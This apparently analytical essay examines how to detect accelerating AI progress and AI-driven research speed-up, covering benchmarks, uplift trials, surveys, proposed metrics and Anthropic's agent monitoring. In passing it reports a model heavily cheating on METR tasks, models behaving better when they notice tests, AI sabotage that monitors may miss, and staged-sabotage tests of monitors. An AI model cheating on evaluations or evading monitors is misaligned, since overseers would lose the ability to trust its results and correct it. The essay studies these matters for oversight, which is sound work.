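The index has already shown one large change of pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the 17 models that set a new record. Of the 5,000 breakpoint dates tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch's summary gives this as a 90% acceleration.

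A trend line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples from the record-setting AI models, with repeats allowed, and fitted both lines to each sample. The bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on one measure and about 80% on the other.

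Epoch used the same kind of resampling to get uncertainty ranges. In the middle 90% of the results, the earlier pace ranged from 6 to 11 points a year, the later pace from 13 to 18, and the speed-up from 1.3x to 3.1x. The breakpoint could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. So with about twenty months of data from after the change, Epoch could be fairly confident that progress had sped up, but couldn't tell whether the pace had risen by a third or tripled.

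That analysis did not test whether progress had been speeding up smoothly all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well each predicted the performance of later models. They included an exponential curve and one that goes to infinity at a finite date, as the simple model of a self-improvement loop does when r is above 1. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. But several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

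Epoch attributes the change to developers letting models do more computation while answering, relying more on reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning, all within a few months. People came up with these methods when AI still wrote very little of the code at companies such as Anthropic.

The pace of progress therefore nearly doubled with hardly any contribution from AI research done by AI. A warning system triggered by any doubling might have produced a false alarm in 2025. Anthropic's requirement that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling is meant to prevent this. The faster pace also makes a later acceleration caused by AI harder to detect, because it now has to stand out against about 15 points a year instead of 8.

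No second break had appeared in public models by late summer 2026. Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI found that the record score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

### How long a doubled pace takes to show

Suppose the baseline is 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles to 30. The new trend then rises 1.25 points further above the old one each month. Individual models also score above or below the trend. If this scatter has a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes a little more than three months for a typical new model to score two standard deviations (4 points) above the old trend.

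A standard deviation of 2 points is a realistic scatter, since it would give a 90% range about as wide as the one Epoch reported for a record-setting model in early December 2025, 152.0 to 158.6. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend line stood at about 165. With that much scatter, a shortfall of about 2.5 points is not evidence of a slowdown.

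One high score is also weak evidence of a speed-up. A model on the old trend would score 4 points above it by chance about one time in 44. Since late 2024, models have set a new record every seven or eight weeks. Over two years at that rate, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about one in four.

An analyst needs several models to establish that the slope itself has changed. The table is based on three assumptions: a new model arrives every two months after the change, the analyst knows the old pace and the scatter exactly, and she fits a line to the new models alone. The last column gives the range in which her estimate would usually fall, which is two standard errors either side of the true value.

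| Months since the pace doubled | New models | Gap from the old trend (points) | Estimated pace relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.9x to 3.1x |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 1.3x to 2.7x |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 1.5x to 2.5x |
| 12 | 6 | 15 | 1.6x to 2.4x |

After six months she might still see no acceleration. After eight she would very probably see one, but even after a year she could easily mistake a doubling for a rise of two-thirds. If she knew the date of the change, she could start the new line where the old one ended and get in four months the precision that otherwise takes eight. But nobody knows the date in advance, and Epoch's range for the 2024 breakpoint is 17 months wide.

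Ho and colleagues tested a faster method for detecting acceleration on simulated data. It fits a line with one bend to the record-setting models and reports an acceleration when the second slope exceeds the first by a set factor. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months if every model sped up. More noise delayed detection considerably. On data with no acceleration, the method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

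These delays are uncomfortably close to the warning time in the simple model of a self-improvement loop. With r at 2, the pace takes eight months to go from 2x to 10x, which is also how long the analyst needs to be reasonably sure of a doubling. In a real loop she would need somewhat less time, because the pace would keep rising and the gap would widen faster. A company can also get more data points than the public has by testing unfinished models. Still, a developer that wants to act in time would probably have to respond to the two-to-three-month alarm, even though it is often wrong. False alarms are tolerable if the first response takes little effort, such as checking the research records to see where recent gains came from, but much less so if it is a halt to training.

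### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a more intuitive unit than the index's. METR gives a model a set of software tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. It then fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against those times and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A twelve-hour horizon means that the model is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people twelve hours. The model itself may take a different amount of time, and it may still fail at shorter tasks.

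Since the horizon has grown exponentially, the natural measure of its pace is its doubling time. METR first estimated a long-run doubling time of about seven months, or a factor of 3.3 a year. The same research found that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, which is a factor of eight a year and, as Ho and colleagues point out, an acceleration of 75%. Epoch looked for a breakpoint in METR's data and found an acceleration of only 40%, in October 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most recent figure, citing The Information: 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year.

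METR's original tasks then became too easy. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its estimated horizon was twelve hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, which looked like a dramatic acceleration. But the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit on the estimate, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that the acceleration may have been a statistical artefact.

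Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different measurement problem in June 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. According to figures in R&D World, Sol's result depended almost entirely on whether such attempts were counted as failures.

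| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Discarding the attempts removed data from several of the longest tasks, which METR needed most. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of twelve hours less than five months earlier. Compared with that, the lowest number would mean that progress had stalled and the highest that the horizon had doubled more than four times, a range too wide for any rule about a doubled pace to work.

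METR has since extended its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), an update on public models, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

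Progress on work that calls for judgement looks less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may be more valuable for early warning than another doubling of the horizon. Toner and colleagues had found no benchmarks for research strategy and leadership, and designing a useful evaluation is at least a step towards such work. A success rate that starts at zero also leaves plenty of room to detect improvement.

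### Algorithmic efficiency

The third approach measures how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls. This is closer to what a self-improvement loop would speed up, because research alone can produce better training methods but not more chips.

Ho and colleagues start from families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in size. Within a family, capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

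C = k log F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and found an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for the best models of each period and found it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

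The paper also gives results from other methods, and they differ enormously.

| Method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Later models that match earlier ones with less compute | 10x | 2x to 400x |

Some of these methods have known biases. Using all models to estimate k, for example, attributes to compute gains that came from better algorithms. The direct comparison in the last row depends on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that pair would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, every year.

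If the pace doubled, a sixfold yearly gain would become a 36-fold gain, which is still inside the range for the ordinary pace in the first row. Comparing two periods would cancel part of the error, because the same uncertain k applies to both. But the yearly rise in b is also poorly known, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.48 when k is taken from the first Llama family.

The estimates are more useful for working out how much AI would have to contribute to double the overall pace. Total capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms supplied about 0.3 of that. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total means raising the algorithmic part from 0.3 to 0.85, almost three times its old rate. If better algorithms supply only 0.1 units a year, the low end of the range, their contribution would have to rise to 6.5 times its old rate. By the time an index shows a doubling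 caused by AI, research on algorithms may already have been running at well over twice its old pace.

### Faults that the measures share

All of these measures have the problem that tests quickly become too easy, and it gets worse if progress accelerates. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a test in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The test went from too hard to nearly useless in six months, and the choice of software changed the score by 37 percentage points.

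New questions can restore some of the lost information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, notes that the same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months. But replacing tests this often is expensive, and each new test makes results harder to compare with those from earlier years. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them.

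Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on the choice of baseline. Ho and colleagues measured the 2024 acceleration at 1.95x using data from 2023 onwards, and at about 1.7x with earlier models included. Epoch's later analysis gave 1.85x, and comparing reasoning models with all others gives more than 2x. On Epoch's figures, the pace of progress after April 2024 would have been close to double Anthropic's earlier baseline, the pace from 2018 to 2024, even though people did nearly all the research. Anthropic's current baseline avoids this problem, but someone has to decide when AI's help became significant.

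Developers also train models with benchmarks in mind, which could raise scores faster than ability. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with benchmarks they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring. Even a real bias would not change the measured pace if it raised every model by the same amount. But the comparison could not detect a drift that affects both groups of benchmarks, such as models getting better at test-like problems in general.

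That kind of drift is plausible, because reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch notes that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks rarely punished mistakes or required a model to economise on anything, and never involved working with others, limits that METR itself acknowledged. Witkin also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and biased.

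If such tasks exaggerated ability by a constant factor, the doubling time would still be right. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the exaggeration is growing. He compares METR's trend with OpenAI's internal data and finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. Four months is very little data for estimating a slope, as the worked example shows, and OpenAI chose what to publish. But if Naam is right, public benchmarks could show that the pace has doubled when the research they are meant to represent has sped up much less.

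Unreleased models can distort the measurement the other way. Epoch dates each model by its release, so a constant delay between finishing and releasing models would make every warning late without changing the slope. A growing delay would also hide part of the acceleration. Suppose a company's pace doubles to 30 points a year while its release delay grows from two months to five. Over that year the public sees only nine months of the company's progress, or 22.5 points, so the pace appears to have risen by half. Something similar may already have affected the figures for Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment, which found that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, used a steeper benchmark trend than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

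## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The pace of AI progress nearly doubled in 2024, when people were still doing almost all the research, so a company that sees another doubling has to work out how much of it comes from AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

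Several steps separate AI doing some of the work from models getting better. AI takes over certain tasks, staff get more done, their extra output leads to better training methods, and those methods make the next model more capable. Some of the gain can be lost at each step. Companies publish the most about the first step, how much work AI does, which is the furthest from the pace of progress.

### How much of the work AI does

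The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic it was more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for new code at Google. These figures may not be comparable, since one company could count every autocomplete suggestion a programmer accepts and the other only code an agent wrote by itself. The amount of code is also a poor guide to the amount of research. An agent may write 500 lines where a good engineer would write 50, and a one-line change to a training method may be worth more than either.

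The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day, but that the real productivity gain was unclear. Part of the reason is that people still have to review the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this review as the new constraint, the kind of bottleneck that Amdahl's law predicts.

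Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers research as well as coding. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that AI "leads" work at this level. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

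In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model could easily take an enthusiastic message about an agent at face value and miss the two days a researcher spent preparing the task. It might also overrate work done by copies of itself. To check for this, people could rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic could also run the same version of Claude on the records for both months, so that a change in the rater would not be mistaken for a change in the work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that other laboratories could reproduce the index with outside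 validation.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. Suppose a quarter of tasks needed a researcher to step in three or four times in February, and the same tasks needed only a quick check at the end in August. Even if Claude's ability rose steadily, these tasks would all have moved from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. The share at AL5 could likewise stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly. A better early warning would be the human time each AL4 task still takes, because that should fall before any task reaches AL5.

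In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks partly because staff give it jobs nobody would otherwise have done, in which case models would improve no faster.

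OpenAI supported its claim to have an automated research intern with a wider range of figures. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than people did. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's prices for outside developers, and the 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. Researchers who ran experiments were also running more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its supply of chips had grown too.

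An agent-workday counts running time, so three agents that spend a day repeating the same mistake still count as three workdays. A drop in requests for help, reported in the same document, may be better evidence. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Nobody was trying to impress anyone by asking fewer questions, so this drop is harder to inflate than the amount of computing used.

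In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also reported that success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. Naam nevertheless considers OpenAI's record on real research tasks to be flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). Such data are hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. They may give agents harder tasks of the same length each month, which can keep the success rate flat even as the agents improve, or learn which tasks agents are good at, which can raise the rate even if the agents stay the same. Another difficulty is that an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks where the result was uncertain. Repeating a fixed set of old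 research tasks with each new model would show whether the agents or the choice of tasks had changed.

Case studies can test whether a whole research project succeeds. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two papers is a very small sample, and their authors may have been hard on answers that differed from their own. Even so, if AI's contribution had been measured in hours or lines of code, AI would have appeared to do nearly all the work on two projects that failed.

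### Trials and surveys of uplift

Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial. The result of the best-known trial surprised its participants.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Every programmer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so differences in skill could not explain the result.

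The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before they started, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026, because the trial was small, the tools are now old, and the programmers knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to add. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is of more lasting interest. Just after finishing the work, they thought it had taken 0.80 times as long with AI as without, when it had actually taken 1.19 times as long. They were wrong about whether AI had helped at all, and they overestimated their speed with it by a factor of about 1.5.

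METR started another trial in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026, in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the uplift. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it in a trial.

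Companies mostly rely on staff surveys instead. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model in February 2026, 16 employees estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Two months later, the average estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about fourfold. By October, employees said in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

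METR regarded the Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys, citing METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

One cause of error is that people judge the overall speedup by the task that changed most. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four hours interpreting results and talking to colleagues, and AI cuts the coding to half an hour. She remembers the eightfold improvement in coding, but the whole day's work now takes four and a half hours instead of eight, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

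Survey questions about AI's effect on productivity can be ambiguous. If a researcher used to make five charts a week and now makes forty with AI, she may say that AI has made her many times more productive, because making all forty by hand would take her days. But most of the charts may be of little use to her. The relevant measure for research progress is how much longer she would need to produce work of equal value without AI.

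Chan and colleagues point out that surveys can also understate the speedup from AI. People get used to AI and expect more before they call something a meaningful gain. Once AI does a task completely, they may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. The factor of 1.5 from METR's first trial therefore can't serve as a standard correction. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by it would give about 2.7, but nobody knows whether the error was the same for different people using much better tools.

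In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. The median employee in that month's survey reported a doubling. Both figures could be right, because an employee's productivity and the company's pace of progress are different quantities.

### From uplift to pace

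Suppose AI makes 80% of research labour ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours for the unchanged part and 8 for the rest, or 28 in total, so labour as a whole is 100/28 ≈ 3.6 times faster.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula like this one:

P = L^a × K^(1 − a)

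P is the pace of research, L is labour, K is computing power, and a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If labour and computing power matter equally, a is one half, and labour that is 3.6 times faster makes research only √3.6 ≈ 1.9 times faster when the supply of chips is unchanged.

Three people asked how much AI speeds up research could therefore honestly give different answers. An employee who thinks of her coding would say 10x, a manager who adds up working hours would say 3.6x, and a director who looks at research results would say 1.9x.

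The result depends heavily on a, which nobody has measured well. The table's fivefold speedup in labour is the most that AI could achieve by doing 80% of the work, even instantly, if people do the rest at their old speed.

| Weight of labour (a) | Pace if labour is 2x faster | Pace if labour is 3.6x faster | Pace if labour is 5x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.2x |
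| 0.8 | 1.7x | 2.8x | 3.6x |

Anthropic's public statements would fit a low value of a. If staff were twice as productive in February 2026 and Amodei's estimate of a 15–20% speedup was right, a was between 0.20 and 0.26. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Ten times a fourfold uplift is 40x, and 40^a equals 2 when a is about 0.19.

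But the same statements would also make sense if management didn't believe the survey. With a at 0.5, a true uplift of about 1.4x would produce a speed-up of just under 20%. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If labour becomes ten times faster, research will go 1.6 times as fast with a at 0.2, and 3.2 times as fast with a at 0.5. Better surveys alone could not settle the matter, because someone also has to measure how much labour contributes.

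The formula may also be too optimistic. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu, who argue that labour and computing power are complements in frontier experiments, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. In the extreme case, making researchers faster would achieve nothing once every chip was busy.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and AI research does not directly speed up that growth. On Ho and colleagues' central estimates, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about 0.3 from better algorithms and 0.25 from more computing power. If a tenfold speedup on most research tasks makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times faster, capability would rise by 0.57 + 0.25 = 0.82 units a year, or 1.5 times the old pace.

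Doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast, so labour would have to become eight times faster if a is one half. AI that does 80% of the work makes labour at most five times faster. To make it eight times faster, AI would have to do at least 87.5% of the work, and nearly all of it if AI were only ten times as fast as people.

These percentages are at least as uncertain as Ho and colleagues' estimates, on which they depend. They also describe a single moment and leave out how better models speed up the next round of research. Still, they help explain how a company can automate most of its research and see its models improve only somewhat faster. They don't justify waiting for full automation before looking for a large speedup. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before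 automating all of it.

### Fourteen metrics for AI companies

Chan and colleagues, most of whom worked on the project at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose fourteen metrics to give a fuller view. The metrics cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. The researchers describe tests of research ability as leading indicators and warn that many of the other metrics lag. The table's finer distinctions are based on what each metric measures.

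| Metric | Leads or lags | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Leads | Test tasks are tidier than research, and answers can leak into training data |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Leads | Results depend on the tasks and on people's skill |
| Tests of whether monitors catch planned sabotage | Leads, for failures of oversight | AI that follows orders to cheat may act differently from AI that cheats unprompted |
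| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Leads, for failures of oversight | Models may notice the test and behave better |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Lags | The gain may come from people, better data or larger training runs |
| Staff views on productivity | Lags | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Either | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | Lags | Company priorities may have changed |
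| Defects in AI's work | Lags | Reviewers may miss unfamiliar kinds of error |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Either | Successful concealment looks like good behaviour |
| Number and performance of researchers | Lags | Hiring also depends on funding and the job market |
| Uses of computing power | Lags | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| Computing's share of research spending | Lags | Larger training runs also raise it |
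| Actions AI may take without approval | Can lead | Practice may be laxer than the rules |

Permission lists can give early warning because a company usually decides to let agents start large training runs before they start many. Chan and colleagues also consider the lists fairly easy to compile, since any company that uses agents has to make such decisions anyway. A list that grows every month could be a sign that people are about to give up some of their remaining control.

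Company accounts can help show whether AI is replacing human work in research, since computing should then take up more of the research budget and salaries less. But computing's share can also rise for other reasons. For example, if a company spends $4 billion a year on research computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else, computing's share is 80%. If the company doubles the size of its training runs and experiments, the share rises to 89% even if AI does no more of the research than before.

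It is therefore more useful to separate the chips that run AI for the company's own researchers from those used for training. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with the computing used to serve customers, which would help distinguish automation from general growth. Companies track their chips closely for planning and billing, so the data should exist. Competitors could learn a great deal from it, so the paper recommends confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published.

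Records of researchers' time would help most with the calculation in the previous section, because they show what people still do. Chan and colleagues imagine software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen, such as writing code, designing an experiment, instructing an agent or reviewing its work. A steady shift of time from doing research to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and many employees would dislike it. But it would show better than a survey whether the remaining fifth of the work consists of meetings, checking or choosing the next experiment.

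The number of researchers a company employs is a weaker signal than it seems of how much AI speeds up its research. Until AI can do everything, it may make researchers more valuable by helping each one achieve more, so a company could keep hiring them almost until it no longer needs them.

Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the final bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people. Raising its share of the work from 40% to 80% makes the work go about three times as fast. Raising it from 95% to 99% has about the same effect, but a chart of AI's share would seem to level off. A company could make the second speedup visible by charting the share of work that people still do on a logarithmic scale, where every halving takes up the same space. The fall from 5% to 1% would then look larger than the fall from 60%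 to 20%.

### Whether people can still check the work

Several of the fourteen metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if the pace of progress stays the same. Agents may produce more work than people can review, or researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. AI could also narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check work and by keeping fuller records than people do.

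Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to its September figures, reported by Mint. An automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and around 50 of the most serious cases went to a person.

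It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the oversight is good. If the monitor blocked fewer actions next year, agents might be behaving better, or they might be better at avoiding detection. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI in a test environment to sabotage experiments or plant hidden weaknesses in code, and recording how often the monitors notice. If the monitors caught half of these attempts, the true rate of bad behaviour might be about twice the recorded rate. Real attempts could be harder to spot than staged ones, but even a rough correction would make the figure of one in 47,000 far more informative.

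The paper also recommends checking random samples of AI's work for defects and recording how closely people had reviewed each sample. More defects at the same level of review would suggest that AI's work needs more oversight than before.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Anthropic has published related figures for one week of July 2026, when safety work used about 6% of the computing for its AI research and development and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. So AI-driven research was tilted somewhat more towards safety than the rest, at least that week. But these figures measure the computing used, and doubling the computing for safety research need not double its findings.

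### Which metrics companies can game

Companies have reason to overstate these numbers, because a high degree of automation impresses customers and investors. But Chan and colleagues note that a company might instead understate its automation for fear of government intervention. The same company could easily switch from overstating to understating as it approached a threshold in its own safety policy.

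The share of code written by AI is among the easiest figures to manipulate, because a company can decide what counts. Survey results change with the wording of the question, and staff know which answer their employer would like. A count of attempted sabotage falls if the company looks less carefully. Figures for spending and chip use are harder to falsify because they must match invoices and electricity use, though managers still choose the categories. Test scores are most trustworthy when an outside organisation keeps the tasks secret and runs the tests itself.

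Common definitions would help, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a start. It lists the tasks in AI research, adapting the US government's catalogue of about 1,000 jobs, whose tasks are too broad to show which parts of AI research have changed. OpenAI used the list, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, to classify what its agents do. If every company did the same, outsiders could at least see whether agents were moving from building things to deciding what to build.

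### An experiment to find the cause

Even honestly reported, comparable metrics would mostly show correlation, because agents do more work at the same time as the company buys more chips and models improve faster. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is tentative, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). More benchmark scores alone would not make it much firmer.

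The best evidence would come from a randomised experiment inside a company. Half of its research teams, chosen at random, would get the newest model for three months, while the other half kept using the model from six months earlier. METR had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI, but this experiment would avoid much of that problem because every team would still have AI. The company should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share code and ideas. Within each half, some teams would also get twice as much computing power. This builds on Cunningham and colleagues' proposal to vary labour and computing power at random, and would help to estimate both a and the effect of AI.

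Studies of how much AI speeds up AI research should measure research progress rather than activity. An independent group could add each team's improvements to a standard small model and measure how much less computing the model then needs to reach a fixed score on tests the teams had never seen.

Research results vary a great deal, so the number of teams matters. Suppose a team's output typically ranges from half to twice the usual amount. With 16 teams in each half, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of output from the newest model. Detecting a 30% gain with the same reliability would require about 112 teams in each half, more than most companies could supply. The experiment could detect an effect large enough to serve as a warning, but it would probably miss the modest one that Amodei described.

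Some of the difference would disappear when teams with the better model shared their improvements with the others. Three months is too short to test ideas that take a year to produce results, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The experiment would measure only the gain from one model to the next, so the company would have to repeat it with each new model to estimate the total effect of AI.

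Interruptions provide an easier but weaker test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, its reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. A company could compare the results of restricted projects, before and after such a restriction, with those of unrestricted projects. But the restricted projects would seldom be typical, and their staff would move to other work, as OpenAI's did. A planned experiment could avoid both problems if it began while enough researchers could still do their jobs with an older model.

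## Anthropic's early-warning threshold in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic had to use surveys, test scores and internal records to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress. In February it rated the danger from automated research as very low, and in November it told investors that it had met its threshold. METR examined the company's reasoning in May and again in the autumn. It found a larger acceleration than it had expected but could publish only part of the evidence.

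### The February risk report

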